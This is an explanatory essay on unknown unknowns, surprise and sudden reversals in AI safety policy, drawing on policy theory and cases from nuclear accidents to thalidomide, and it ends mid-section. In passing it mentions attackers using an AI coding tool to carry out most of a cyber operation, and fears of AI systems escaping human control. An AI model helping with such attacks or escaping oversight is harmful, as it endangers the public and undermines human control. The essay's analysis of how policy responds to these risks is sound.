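# Unknown unknowns and sudden reversals in AI safety policy

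## What an unknown unknown is and how it could reverse a policy

An unknown unknown is a development that a particular person or organisation has not thought of, and so has no probability or plan for. Engineers were using the term in the 1950s, and economists, ecologists and security researchers later adopted it. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments are writing rules for a technology whose abilities nobody forecasts well.

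AI safety policy means the laws, executive orders, standards and official guidance that governments use to try to limit harm from AI systems. Parts of it have changed direction quickly. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required some AI developers to report to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*). Anyone who had based a budget or a research programme on the order had to reconsider their plans. Reversals like this can lead people to argue that nobody should rely on present policy because the future holds surprises. That argument is reasonable but has several flaws, which are easier to find once the terms are clear.

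### Known and unknown unknowns

The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous in February 2002, when a journalist at a Pentagon press briefing asked Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, about reports that found no direct link between Saddam Hussein's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied by distinguishing facts people know, gaps they know they have (known unknowns), and gaps they do not know they have (unknown unknowns). In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he gives the extent of Iran's nuclear programme as an example of a known unknown and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of an unknown unknown. He had met a version of the idea in the late 1990s, on a commission on missile threats. Its members worried that intelligence briefers who had no information about an activity would infer that it had not happened. Some foreign missile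 programmes later proved more advanced than the briefers had thought.

The attacks of 2001 were not unknown to the people who planned them. In *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) make their definitions depend on the person. For any question, a person has a "subjective space of possibilities", which contains the answers that the person has imagined and believes possible. They use the example of roulette, where a European wheel has the numbers 0 to 36 and an American wheel adds a pocket marked 00. A player who has only ever seen European wheels sits down at an American table and never thinks of 00. Another player knows both kinds but mistakes this wheel for a European one and rules 00 out. Both can lose to 00, which the croupier knew about all along. If someone tells them which wheel it is, 00 becomes part of their spaces of possibilities. A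 claim that something "was an unknown unknown" is therefore incomplete without a person and a date.

Faulkner and colleagues use "unknown unknown" only for cases in which a person has not noticed the question at all. When she sees the question but misses one of the answers, they use the term "unimagined possibilities". In both cases a planner has no probability and no plan for what was missed, so a broader usage that covers both is convenient for policy.

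### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction eighty years before the briefing. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. He called all other cases "uncertainty", which usually arises because a situation is too nearly unique to belong to such a group. An insurer with records of ten thousand houses faces risk, while a minister deciding whether to license AI models faces uncertainty because there is no large set of similar past decisions to consult. Knight conceded that the difference may not affect how people act in a single decision, since the minister will still turn her hunch into a probability of success and act on it.

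Unknown unknowns mostly fall outside this scheme. Faulkner and colleagues point out that Knight and John Maynard Keynes wrote chiefly about outcomes that people can already name. Keynes's 1937 examples of uncertain matters included the price of copper in twenty years' time and the prospect of a European war. No one could calculate the chances, but people knew that the price would be some number and that the war would either come or not. Knight goes further in one passage, where he lists what makes conduct uncertain. For completeness, he includes occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

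Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how actions lead to them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) also include disagreement over how to value the results. Such disagreement is common in AI policy, where two officials can accept the same forecast and differ on whether it is good news. Deep uncertainty does not require unknown unknowns, since it can exist even when all the parties know the same list of possible futures. But Lempert and colleagues warn that the long term may depend on forces that are hard to imagine from today's experience, and in that case the two ideas overlap.

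### Three grades of surprise

Nassim Taleb's book *The Black Swan* (2007) popularized the idea of surprise under the name "black swan". He uses the term for an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and looks explicable afterwards. Faulkner and colleagues recount that Europeans used the black swan as a byword for the impossible from Roman times until a Dutch party found some in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century.

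The label "unknown unknown" covers failures that need different remedies. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, separates events unknown to everyone, events that others knew of but the analyst did not, and events that the analyst dismissed as too improbable. The invented cases below illustrate these three degrees of surprise in policy.

An *unconceived* development is one that nobody had described before it happened. Any example has to come from the past, because describing a future development would mean someone had conceived of it. Suppose a customs office in 1894 had listed every way it could think of to look inside a sealed trunk. Neither its list nor anyone else's would have included X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the next year.

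An *unlisted* development is one that someone had described but that was missing from the planners' list. Suppose a ministry's AI unit lists twelve dangers from chatbots. Thousands of people then use chatbots to write tax appeals, which was not on the list, and the appeals overwhelm the tribunals. The tribunal clerks had complained of the first signs in their staff newsletter for a year, but no one in the unit read it.

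An *underweighted* development was on the list but was given too low a probability. Suppose the same unit estimates a one-in-500 chance per year of a two-week outage at the country's main AI supplier and writes no plan for it, and the outage happens in March.

The outage is not strictly an unknown unknown, because the unit had thought of it. It belongs with the other two cases because, afterwards, all three look like events the officials had no plan for. One outage also does not prove that the estimate of one in five hundred was wrong. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017) explains that an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one installation has a probability of about 1 in 100 across a hundred installations, which makes it much less surprising. Similarly, a ministry with a long list of unlikely events should expect a few of them to happen.

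Wider reading and more varied advisers can reveal unlisted developments, and practice at forecasting can correct underweighted ones. These methods do little about developments that no one has conceived of. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association considers such unconceived events not so likely where knowledge is strong and experience extensive, as in petroleum. The AI field has far less knowledge and experience to draw on, so this view is only modestly reassuring there.

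### Reversals and where they come from

A policy reversal is a change in the direction of an official position within months. The clearest sign is that the government now discourages conduct it used to demand, or demands conduct it used to discourage. A minister's pessimistic speech does not count, because it is not an official position. Raising the size at which a company must report is only a change of degree, and enforcing a rule slightly less each year for a decade is too gradual to be a reversal. Postponements are harder to classify. Starting a duty a year late does not change the policy's direction, but a government that postpones the duty every time it falls due has in effect abandoned it.

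Most people who warn of reversals have surprises about the technology in mind. Kolt and colleagues explain why AI is prone to these. The error that developers measure during training falls in a regular way as models, data and computing power grow, so the general trend is fairly predictable, but it is harder to predict which tasks a model will manage. They cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Terence Tao, a mathematician, expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, against 2% for earlier models. Kolt and colleagues count the jump as defying Tao's prediction, though most of the problems remained unsolved. In the terms above, this was an underweighted development, because plenty of people expected AI to improve at mathematics but not so soon.

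The political reaction to a technology can surprise forecasters even when the technology does nothing new. Suppose a voice-cloning tool does exactly what its testers predicted and sells modestly for two years. Then a swindler uses it on a cabinet minister's mother, and a government that had promised light regulation bans the tool in five weeks. The forecasters were right about the technology, but they didn't foresee who the victim would be or that the case would open a policy window, a short period in which a measure that was politically impossible can pass.

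An election, like a pending court judgment or the expiry of a statute, is a known unknown. Its date and candidates are known in advance, and polls give rough odds. Faulkner and colleagues observe that questions with two possible answers leave hardly any room for unimagined ones, although unnoticed influences may still decide which answer comes true. The revocation of Biden's executive order was also a known unknown. Any president can revoke an executive order, and everyone knew in October 2023 that the country would vote a year later, so a planner could have written down both outcomes. Counting the revocation itself as evidence for unknown unknowns therefore overstates the case. What the winner would replace the order with was a more open question, and the answer could have been something nobody had imagined.

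### The argument and what would count against it

The argument for distrusting present policy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every list of future developments is incomplete.
2. Some of the omissions will matter to policy.
3. Political attention moves in jumps: a subject lies idle for years and then fills the agenda within weeks.
4. So today's policy is a weak guide to policy in a few years, and plans tied to it are fragile.

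Premise 1 is about lists detailed enough to plan from, since anyone can complete a list on paper by adding "something else" at the bottom or by asking only yes-or-no questions. The premise is hard to doubt for detailed lists, but it could still fail a test that compares the dated lists governments and forecasters have published with what officials ended up dealing with some years later. If the lists included nearly all of it, in enough detail for someone to know what to prepare, the premise would be true only in a trivial sense.

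Premise 2 is easier to challenge, because most omissions from a ministry's list do no harm. It would be weaker if the causes of past reversals had repeatedly been on the official list already, or if preparations for listed events had worked equally well for unlisted ones, as a hospital generator bought for storms also works when hackers bring down the grid. A sceptic may add that nearly every alleged unknown unknown turns out to be something that somebody had described and officials ignored. Premise 2 would still hold in that case, but the remedy would be for officials to read more carefully what others have already written. The law can also narrow what officials look for. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, and Kolt and colleagues object that this largely ignores unpredictable chains of failure across connected systems.

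Premise 3 is a statistical claim. If attention rose and fell in proportion to the problem, year-to-year changes in hearings, budgets and laws would mostly be moderate, and very large changes would be about as rare as in a bell curve. Records showing that pattern would be evidence against the premise, as would a steady interval between each advance in AI and the law passed in response.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not yet follow, because they leave out how often and how far policy moves. They also hold for road traffic, where no list of possible events is complete, some omissions matter, and attention jumps after a bad crash, yet most traffic rules stay the same for decades. To test the conclusion directly, one could count how many of the AI rules in force on some date had not been reversed three or five years later. A high count would refute the first half of the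 conclusion. The count probably depends on the type of legal instrument. A president can undo an executive order alone, while Kolt and colleagues expect the AI Act to be difficult to amend, apart from certain provisions that it allows officials to update.

The claim that plans based on a present rule are fragile needs separate support. Lempert and colleagues argue that a policy carefully optimised for a best-guess forecast may fail when something unexpected happens, and RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls such policies "brittle to surprise". But a plan can follow a present rule without being optimised for it, and little is at stake if its owner can drop it easily. A company that has learned to test its models for faults can use that skill whether or not the law requires the tests. If such plans came through a reversal with small losses, that would be evidence against this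 half of the conclusion.

### An argument that fits every policy

Even if the whole argument is correct, it may still be useless, because "there may be surprises" supports any policy. A minister who wants to license AI developers can cite the possibility of a surprise that kills people, while her opponent can cite the possibility of one that makes the licence obsolete within a year.

Published advice has the same problem. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence* (Bun, 2023), a short commentary on New Zealand's policy, starts from outcomes that are unknown or unknowable. It recommends both precaution, or acting before the evidence of harm is complete, and adaptive policymaking, with pilot schemes and regular reviews. These recommendations conflict when the pilot scheme is itself the suspected danger, and knowing that the outcomes are unknowable doesn't settle which one to follow.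 Kolt and colleagues also favour adaptive rules, and they argue that deep uncertainty justifies early intervention.

If we don't know what a surprise would be or which option it would favor, we have to allow for it equally under every option, so it doesn't help us choose between them. An argument from unknown unknowns is useful only if it also includes a choice the surprise would change, a mechanism that could cause it, or an estimate of how often such surprises happen.

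A ministry may have to choose between a one-year contract with an AI supplier and a cheaper five-year one. Almost any surprise counts against the longer contract, because the ministry cannot leave it. The ministry can conclude this without guessing what the surprise will be. The same reasoning does not always favour waiting, because delay can also be irreversible. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with an epidemic, in which closing a border early may work but closing it late achieves little. Much of the disagreement between people who want AI rules now and people who want none for the present is about which mistake would be easier to undo.

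A mechanism shows which policies are vulnerable to reversal and what could reverse them. For example, "one signature can revoke this order" is a mechanism, and so is "this exemption will last until the first fatal accident", if there is evidence for it.

An estimate of how often rules are reversed can guide planning even when the causes of reversal are unknown. Suppose that a compliance programme pays for itself only if the rule behind it lasts four years. If such rules have a 3% chance of reversal each year, the rule survives with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%, and the programme is a fair bet. At 20% a year, the probability falls to 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the programme is a poor bet. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find because, as Knight argued, each case is close to unique. But he also thought that even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group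 them by almost any similarity. Past reversals in the regulation of other technologies are one such group, though a small one.

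## How a surprise turns into a change of policy

Most surprises don't change policy. Those that do usually go through seven steps: an event, public and official attention, agreement on a cause, a proposal that someone has already drafted, a political opening, a decision, and the end of the period when further decisions are possible.

An invented case shows how they fit together. A fire breaks out at a container port, and film of it leads the evening news for four days. In the second week, investigators report that the port's AI scheduling system had stacked two incompatible chemicals side by side. Two years earlier, the dockers' union had drafted a rule requiring a person to approve every move of hazardous cargo, and the ministry had filed it away. The governing party now faces a by-election in the port city, so the minister signs the union's rule six weeks after the fire. A broader bill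 on AI in logistics comes up in the autumn, but by then a rail strike has taken over the news, and the bill never gets a vote.

If the investigators had needed fourteen months, the ministry would probably have tightened the fire code, because fire was all anyone could be sure of in the second week. The minister would probably have announced a review if the union had not written a proposal. The proposal comes fourth on the list because that is when a minister needs it, but it usually exists long before then, often written with some other event in mind.

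### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why a workable proposal can go unused for years. He described three mostly separate streams of activity, which Schiff (2023) sets out for AI policy in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a matter for government because of an event, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme. In the solutions stream, specialists whom the public rarely sees refine proposals, and the ones that last are technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, interest group activity and who holds office.

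A policy window opens when the three streams come together. Someone still has to connect them, and Kingdon's followers call that person a policy entrepreneur. In the port case, the policy entrepreneur was whoever at the union remembered the old draft and took it back to the ministry.

Kingdon asked people who worked on American health and transport policy what had shaped their agendas. The transport specialists mentioned crises more often. He thought this was partly because transport disasters concentrate their harm. A crash kills a planeload of people at once, while an illness kills the same number one at a time in different hospitals. He also found that officials' personal experiences and powerful public symbols mostly strengthened existing concerns.

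The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits the scheme fairly well. The chatbot reached 100 million users in two months, which brought AI to the attention of politicians who had never thought about it. The European Union already had a draft AI Act, so its lawmakers could amend the text to cover such systems. There was no comparable draft treaty, and the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park a year later ended in a non-binding declaration.

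But a historian can find the three streams behind any law after the fact, because every law needs some problem, some proposal and enough votes to pass. A real test of the scheme would require someone to record the state of each stream beforehand and predict which bills will fail.

Schiff's own study addresses the narrower question of what governments accept as a problem in the first place. He coded 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Many discussed ethics in general terms, but the events and statistics the documents cited were overwhelmingly about economic benefits and competition with other countries. In those years, a Chinese advance in chips would probably have reached the policy agenda more easily than a faulty hiring program. The documents predate ChatGPT, and what agencies wrote may differ from what motivated them.

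### Birkland's focusing events

Thomas Birkland studied the first two steps, the event and the attention. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared four kinds: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), found that most such events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it.

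The results varied with the kind of event and with who was already active in the field. After an oil spill, environmental organisations are ready to name the culprit quickly. The people who know most about earthquakes are engineers, who may have no one to campaign against. Birkland's encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that the same type of event can have different effects at different times.

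These findings about agendas are much stronger evidence that events draw attention than that they lead to decisions, because a subject can dominate the hearings for a year without any change in the law.

Attention also depends on who notices the damage. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay whose writers want an immediate halt to the most advanced AI development, compares two cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was technically sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the operator shut it down anyway. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House stepped in. The essay attributes the difference to visible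 disruption of daily life. Geography may explain some of it too, since Americans were bound to notice their own petrol queues more than a blackout in western Ukraine.

### Why policy stands still and then jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use the term "punctuated equilibrium" for long quiet periods broken by large changes. They attribute this pattern to institutional friction, meaning the rules, procedures and competing business that make it hard for a government to act.

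Suppose a harm grows by one unit a year. One agency can change its budget freely and raises it by one unit a year to match. A second agency needs the consent of several committees, which will consider the matter only when the gap between the harm and the budget reaches six units. Its budget stays flat for five years and then rises by six units in the sixth, so both agencies end up with the same total increase. The second agency's jump would be even larger if the committees panicked and voted for nine units.

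Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare sudden policy change to an earthquake. Two plates of rock press against each other, friction holds them, and pressure builds until they slip. Because the stored pressure drives the slip, it can be violent even if the plates have not suddenly pushed harder. The comparison implies that a modest event can set off a very large policy change if the issue has gone unaddressed for long enough, so the size of the event is a poor guide to the size of the response.

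To look for the pattern, the team collected 32 series of government activity from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. For each series, they measured how much each topic's share of the attention, votes or money changed from one period to the next. Kurtosis describes the shape of the distribution of these changes. A high value means more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more extreme ones than in a bell curve. The team preferred a version called L-kurtosis, which a single unusual year affects less. A bell curve has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12.

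| American series | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Bills introduced in the House | 0.21 |
| Presidential elections | 0.25 |
| Executive orders | 0.25 |
| Statutes | 0.25 |
| *New York Times* stories | 0.28 |
| House elections | 0.30 |
| House hearings | 0.33 |
| Budget authority in 62 categories | 0.48 |
| Total federal spending since 1800 | 0.54 |

Every series has a value well above that of a bell curve, which strongly supports the general claim. Baumgartner and colleagues also argue that the values rise as a matter moves from elections and news through lawmaking to budgets, because acting gets harder at each stage. The American figures support that only in part. Budgets have clearly higher values than everything else, but executive orders and statutes have the same value, even though an order needs one signature and a statute needs majorities in two chambers.

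*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found the pattern in budgets across Western democracies, whether parliamentary or presidential, with mostly small changes and occasional huge ones. It linked the differences between countries to their formal institutions. It also described the distribution as a power law, a specific formula for how quickly changes become rarer as they get larger. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020), written by two of the same researchers and a new coauthor, later warned about such claims. The dispute is about the exact formula, and the kurtosis figures show an excess of very large changes without relying on it.

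Shocks and friction probably both contribute to sudden changes in policy. Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, found that American spending from 1791 to 2010 had three stable periods separated by breaks that coincided with wars or economic collapse. This gives some support to the view that governments are merely responding to sudden changes in the world. French evidence that Baumgartner and colleagues cite counts against that view. When researchers removed the years of war and occupation from French budgets going back to 1820, the pattern of stability and sudden change was nearly as strong.

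This record supports the claim that political attention moves in jumps for governments as a whole, but the claim is less secure for AI. The statistical argument relies on thousands of unrelated problems whose ups and downs average out to a bell curve, and Baumgartner and colleagues say that it does not hold for a single policy area. AI is a single area, and the technology itself might change in jumps. The data also measure only how much attention or money moved, so a tripling of the budget for AI testing would appear as a huge change even though it would not be a reversal.

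Research has also found that governments take up subjects more abruptly than they drop them, and that a programme can continue after the problem it was created for has gone. The threshold for acting on a subject depends on what else a government is dealing with. A war or an economic crisis raises it for all other subjects, while work on one subject lowers it for related ones.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

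Two nuclear accidents show how much a change of policy depends on conditions other than the event itself. On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time. But the accident came twelve days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, and about 140,000 people left their homes. A presidential commission investigated, and the federal regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning. Before the end of the year, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Utilities later cancelled many planned reactors. Foreign governments sent observers and revised their own procedures, but made no treaty.

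On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government kept quiet at first. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden measured abnormally high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident under Swedish pressure. Within about five months, states agreed on two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

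Five conditions seem to help a shock produce an international agreement: an existing institution, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and an available solution. The first two cannot explain why Chernobyl led to an agreement in 1986 and Three Mile Island did not in 1979. The IAEA existed at the time of both accidents, and attribution was clearer in 1979. Everyone knew which reactor had failed in Pennsylvania, whereas other countries learned of the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish plant detected the radiation.

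The most obvious difference between Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 was that Chernobyl harmed other countries, which also explains much of the difference in politics and solutions. The failures in 1979 were in American training and regulation, which Americans could fix at home, and no other government had much reason to want a treaty. In 1986 several governments had contaminated farmland and a grievance against Moscow, where the leadership was committing itself to greater openness. They had also discovered that the Soviet Union had been under no duty to warn its neighbours, a gap that a short treaty could fill.

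Much of the speed was still due to the IAEA already existing. The Soviet Union was a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its Cold War rivals. The agency's staff could both analyse a reactor accident and draft a convention. Starting from nothing takes longer. For example, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even though its sponsors chose a fast procedure.

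The severity of an accident is a weaker guide to whether policy will change. Fukushima in 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. Harm across borders is not enough either. COVID-19 reached every country, and the World Health Organization already existed to bring governments together. But governments argued about whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory, the United States and China blamed each other, and rich countries bought vaccines for their own people first. The resulting pandemic agreement took over three years to negotiate, and by then much of the urgency had gone. It has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

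The five conditions come from a few famous cases, so those cases can't confirm them. The conditions also overlap, as they did in the politics of 1986. They work better as a checklist than as a formula. An accident's importance depends, too, on which outcome we count. If we counted cancelled reactors instead of treaties, Three Mile Island would rank among the most consequential accidents of the century.

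### The Iraq War and the direction of change

A surprise can open a window for policy change without anyone being able to predict which policy will be adopted. For example, members of al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. None of them were acting for Iraq, but the United States invaded Iraq eighteen months later.

*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025) traces how the September 11 attacks led to the invasion of Iraq. George W. Bush had campaigned against nation-building and for a "humble" foreign policy, and his administration was split into several camps. Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to use American power against hostile regimes, and a think tank close to their camp had called for regime change in Iraq since 1997. Secretary of State Colin Powell was wary of acting without allies, and National Security Advisor Condoleezza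 Rice thought mainly about Russia and China. No camp was dominant before September 11, and Buck sees no way that the invasion would have happened without the attacks.

The September 11 attacks made the general outlook of Cheney's camp seem right, although they did not show that Iraq was dangerous. The camp already wanted to act against Iraq, and its members could now argue that a state with a history of making chemical and biological weapons might give them to terrorists. War games in which smallpox killed millions especially alarmed Cheney. The public had not been asking for an invasion, and support grew after the administration began to argue for one.

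Buck draws two lessons for AI. The first is that a disaster could bring in measures that look extreme and are only loosely connected to what happened. For example, a terrorist's use of an AI model might strengthen people who mainly worry about AI systems escaping human control. The second is that these people may be wrong, or may carry out their plans badly. Both happened with the Iraq war, since Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction and the occupation began with the dismissal of most of the Iraqi army.

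Buck admits to not being an expert and having read only a little on the subject. The account also leaves out oil. General John Abizaid, a former head of US Central Command, said in 2007, "Of course it's about oil; we can't really deny that." If he was right, the motives were different from those Buck describes, but people in office still had an aim before the attacks that they could pursue afterwards. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that asking what the logical response to an event is can give a worse forecast than asking which officials it will strengthen and what they already want.

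AI events are at least as open to interpretation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, some analysts argued that cheaper training made each advanced chip more valuable, and so made American export controls more important. Others took the model as evidence that the controls had failed. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers the different responses that several disasters could prompt. After a cyberattack, governments might restrain AI or buy more of it for defence. Anthropic, an AI developer, argued for using AI in defence when it disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used its Claude Code tool to carry out most of a cyber operation. A pandemic could lead to more spending on AI for medicine. Even footage of armed robots might increase demand for them, because the Ukrainian army credits its robots with saving soldiers' lives.

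### The case against relying on wake-up calls

People who want stricter AI rules often accept that their proposals have no chance at present, and expect an accident to change that. They call such an accident a warning shot or a wake-up call, meaning an event that makes extreme risks believable without being a global catastrophe. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht argues that this is a poor basis for a strategy, and he directs the argument at opponents of regulation too. He begins with the Maginot Line, an example of a warning that led to the wrong response. German belligerence in the 1930s alarmed France into speeding up work on its border forts, but in 1940 German forces went around them through the Ardennes.

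Leicht's first objection is that a usable shock may never come. Safeguards on AI models could stop careless and petty misuse while leaving gaps for a few determined groups, so the first visible harm might be enormous. Before that there may be only near misses, such as a model that gives almost correct instructions for a weapon, or a supplier that grows suspicious just before shipping a pathogen to an AI agent. He expects few of these to make national headlines. Job losses might never produce a dramatic moment either, if each year's graduates find slightly fewer openings.

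Three Mile Island counts against a strong version of this objection. It was close to a near miss in terms of deaths, yet it transformed an industry. A more recent case involved no accident. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved able to find thousands of vulnerabilities in critical software. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, reports that this helped turn governments back towards regulation after a year of loosening, and that President Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models soon afterwards. The timing does not prove that Mythos caused the order, but near misses and demonstrations evidently can matter when people see them. Leicht's point holds better for those that companies do not disclose.

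His second objection is that investigators may discover AI's part in a disaster only after the opportunity to change policy has passed. A cyberattack carried out with AI can look like the work of an unusually good team of hackers, and the natural response is to tighten cybersecurity. Establishing the origin of a pandemic can take years. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes the same point about pandemics and adds that, although the developer's records might hold the evidence, an attacker can spread the work over several accounts and models, and the developer may have deleted the conversations or prefer to hide them.

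Cyberattacks are somewhat easier to trace. When intruders broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they changed their code revealed that they were using AI tools. Sometimes the developer comes forward, as Anthropic did. But when the essay was written, it was still unclear whether AI had played any part in an attack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026. A widely shared belief that AI was responsible may be enough to change policy, which helps whoever speaks first, even if they are mistaken.

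The third objection is that a shock may raise the wrong issue. Developers work hardest to prevent the worst harms, so Leicht thinks the shock may come from a lesser harm that few people were watching for, such as a faked video that causes a market panic. If the issue is jobs, ministers will consult unions and employers, and may leave out the specialists in advanced AI. The panel that Bracy reports on lends some support to Leicht's view. Its members spent much of their time on children and chatbots, and Gill Whitehead of Oxford University expected more incidents in that area to bring more regulation.

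The Iraq war only partly answers this objection. Its advocates made their case using the September 11 attacks, which had little to do with Iraq, but they already held posts in the White House and the Pentagon. Outside advisers, such as those at research institutes, don't have that control over the agenda and so have less reason to expect the same success.

Leicht's last objection is that the first shock matters most. He imagines a politician calling staff together to ask what they think about AI, after which parties have positions and soon there are laws to defend. The findings on friction partly support him, because programmes tend to persist once they exist. But in the nuclear cases, the second accident also changed policy. The inspection body that American companies founded after Three Mile Island became the model for a worldwide one after Chernobyl, and Chernobyl produced treaties that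 Three Mile Island had not. Baumgartner and colleagues also note that attention to one problem can make it easier to raise a related one. The first shock probably settles the general direction of policy more firmly within a country than between countries, but two accidents are thin evidence for that.

### What preparation can add

The usual reply to Leicht is that a prepared group can use a window it could not have predicted. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that work on what to do after an ambiguous incident could be unusually valuable because almost nobody is doing it. Leicht partly agrees, and wants advocates to become able to identify AI's role in an incident quickly and to form alliances with groups that care about other harms. But he disagrees about how much anyone should rely on the shock arriving.

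Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, is more critical of hoping for disasters. She expects that, by default, a death that AI may have caused will lead to a confused discussion of something else, and that people will worry less the next time because they have heard the story before. She thinks an event persuades people only if they immediately see its connection to AI danger, which gives advocates a reason to explain the danger beforehand.

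Preparation also helps only if the people in charge use it. The US State Department had drawn up plans for governing Iraq after an invasion, but the officials who ran the occupation made little use of them.

As an invented example, suppose a serious AI incident has an 80% chance of drawing wide attention. If it does, there is a 50% chance that people trace it to AI in time, then a 70% chance that a suitable proposal is ready, and then a 40% chance that the politics allow it to pass. The chance of a new policy is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 11%. If preparation raises the chance of tracing the incident in time to 80% and the chance of having a proposal ready to 95%, the overall chance more than doubles, to about 24%, but an organisation with no other plan would still probably fail.

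Over three such incidents, if they are independent, the prepared group's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%. Leicht's claim about the first shock and Elmore's about tired audiences both imply that the incidents are not independent. If they are right, the chance stays much closer to 24%, and work done before the first incident is worth far more than work done after it.

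## Four reversals in the regulation of earlier technologies

Earlier technologies have also surprised governments into changing their policies. The four cases below are well documented and differ widely in how long the change took.

| Surprise | Change of policy | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors link thalidomide to birth defects, November 1961 | American law requires proof that drugs work, October 1962 | 11 months |
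| Castle Bravo nuclear test, March 1954 | Treaty bans nuclear tests except underground, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| Scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol limits the chemicals responsible, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | German parliament votes to end nuclear power, June 2011 | Under 4 months |

Only the German decision fully fits the definition of a policy reversal, because the government changed direction within months. The American drug law comes close, since the White House had declined to back the bill and then supported a modified version within one summer. The two treaties took years, so it is harder to tell how much each owed to the surprise behind it.

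### Thalidomide and the American drug law

In 1960 an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, approval was automatic.

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted to change the law, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) gives an example from his hearings. Upjohn charged 14 cents for a diabetes pill that cost one cent to make, and its president testified that the company had set the price by looking at competing treatments.

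Kefauver's bill of 1961 would have made companies license new drugs to their competitors after three years, for a fee of 8%. It would also have let the FDA judge whether drugs worked. In the FDA's interview *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann says that subject came up when a former company executive, who was complaining to the senators about misleading advertisements, added that some of the products didn't work. The effectiveness rule was in the bill from the start, although people often describe the bill as one about prices that turned into a law about effectiveness.

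The manufacturers called the bill an attack on free enterprise, which was a serious charge during the Cold War. The American Medical Association, which relied on the manufacturers' advertising, argued that only practising doctors could decide whether a drug worked. Kefauver refused to give up any provision, and President Kennedy didn't want to use his political influence on the bill. By early 1962 it had stalled.

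The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced the sedative thalidomide in the late 1950s. It seemed almost impossible to overdose on, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, it was sold in 46 countries and advertised as completely safe until November 1961. That month Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, announced that he suspected it of causing severe malformations, including missing and shortened limbs. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion. Swann puts the worldwide total at 8,000 to 10,000 affected babies, plus an unknown number of stillbirths.

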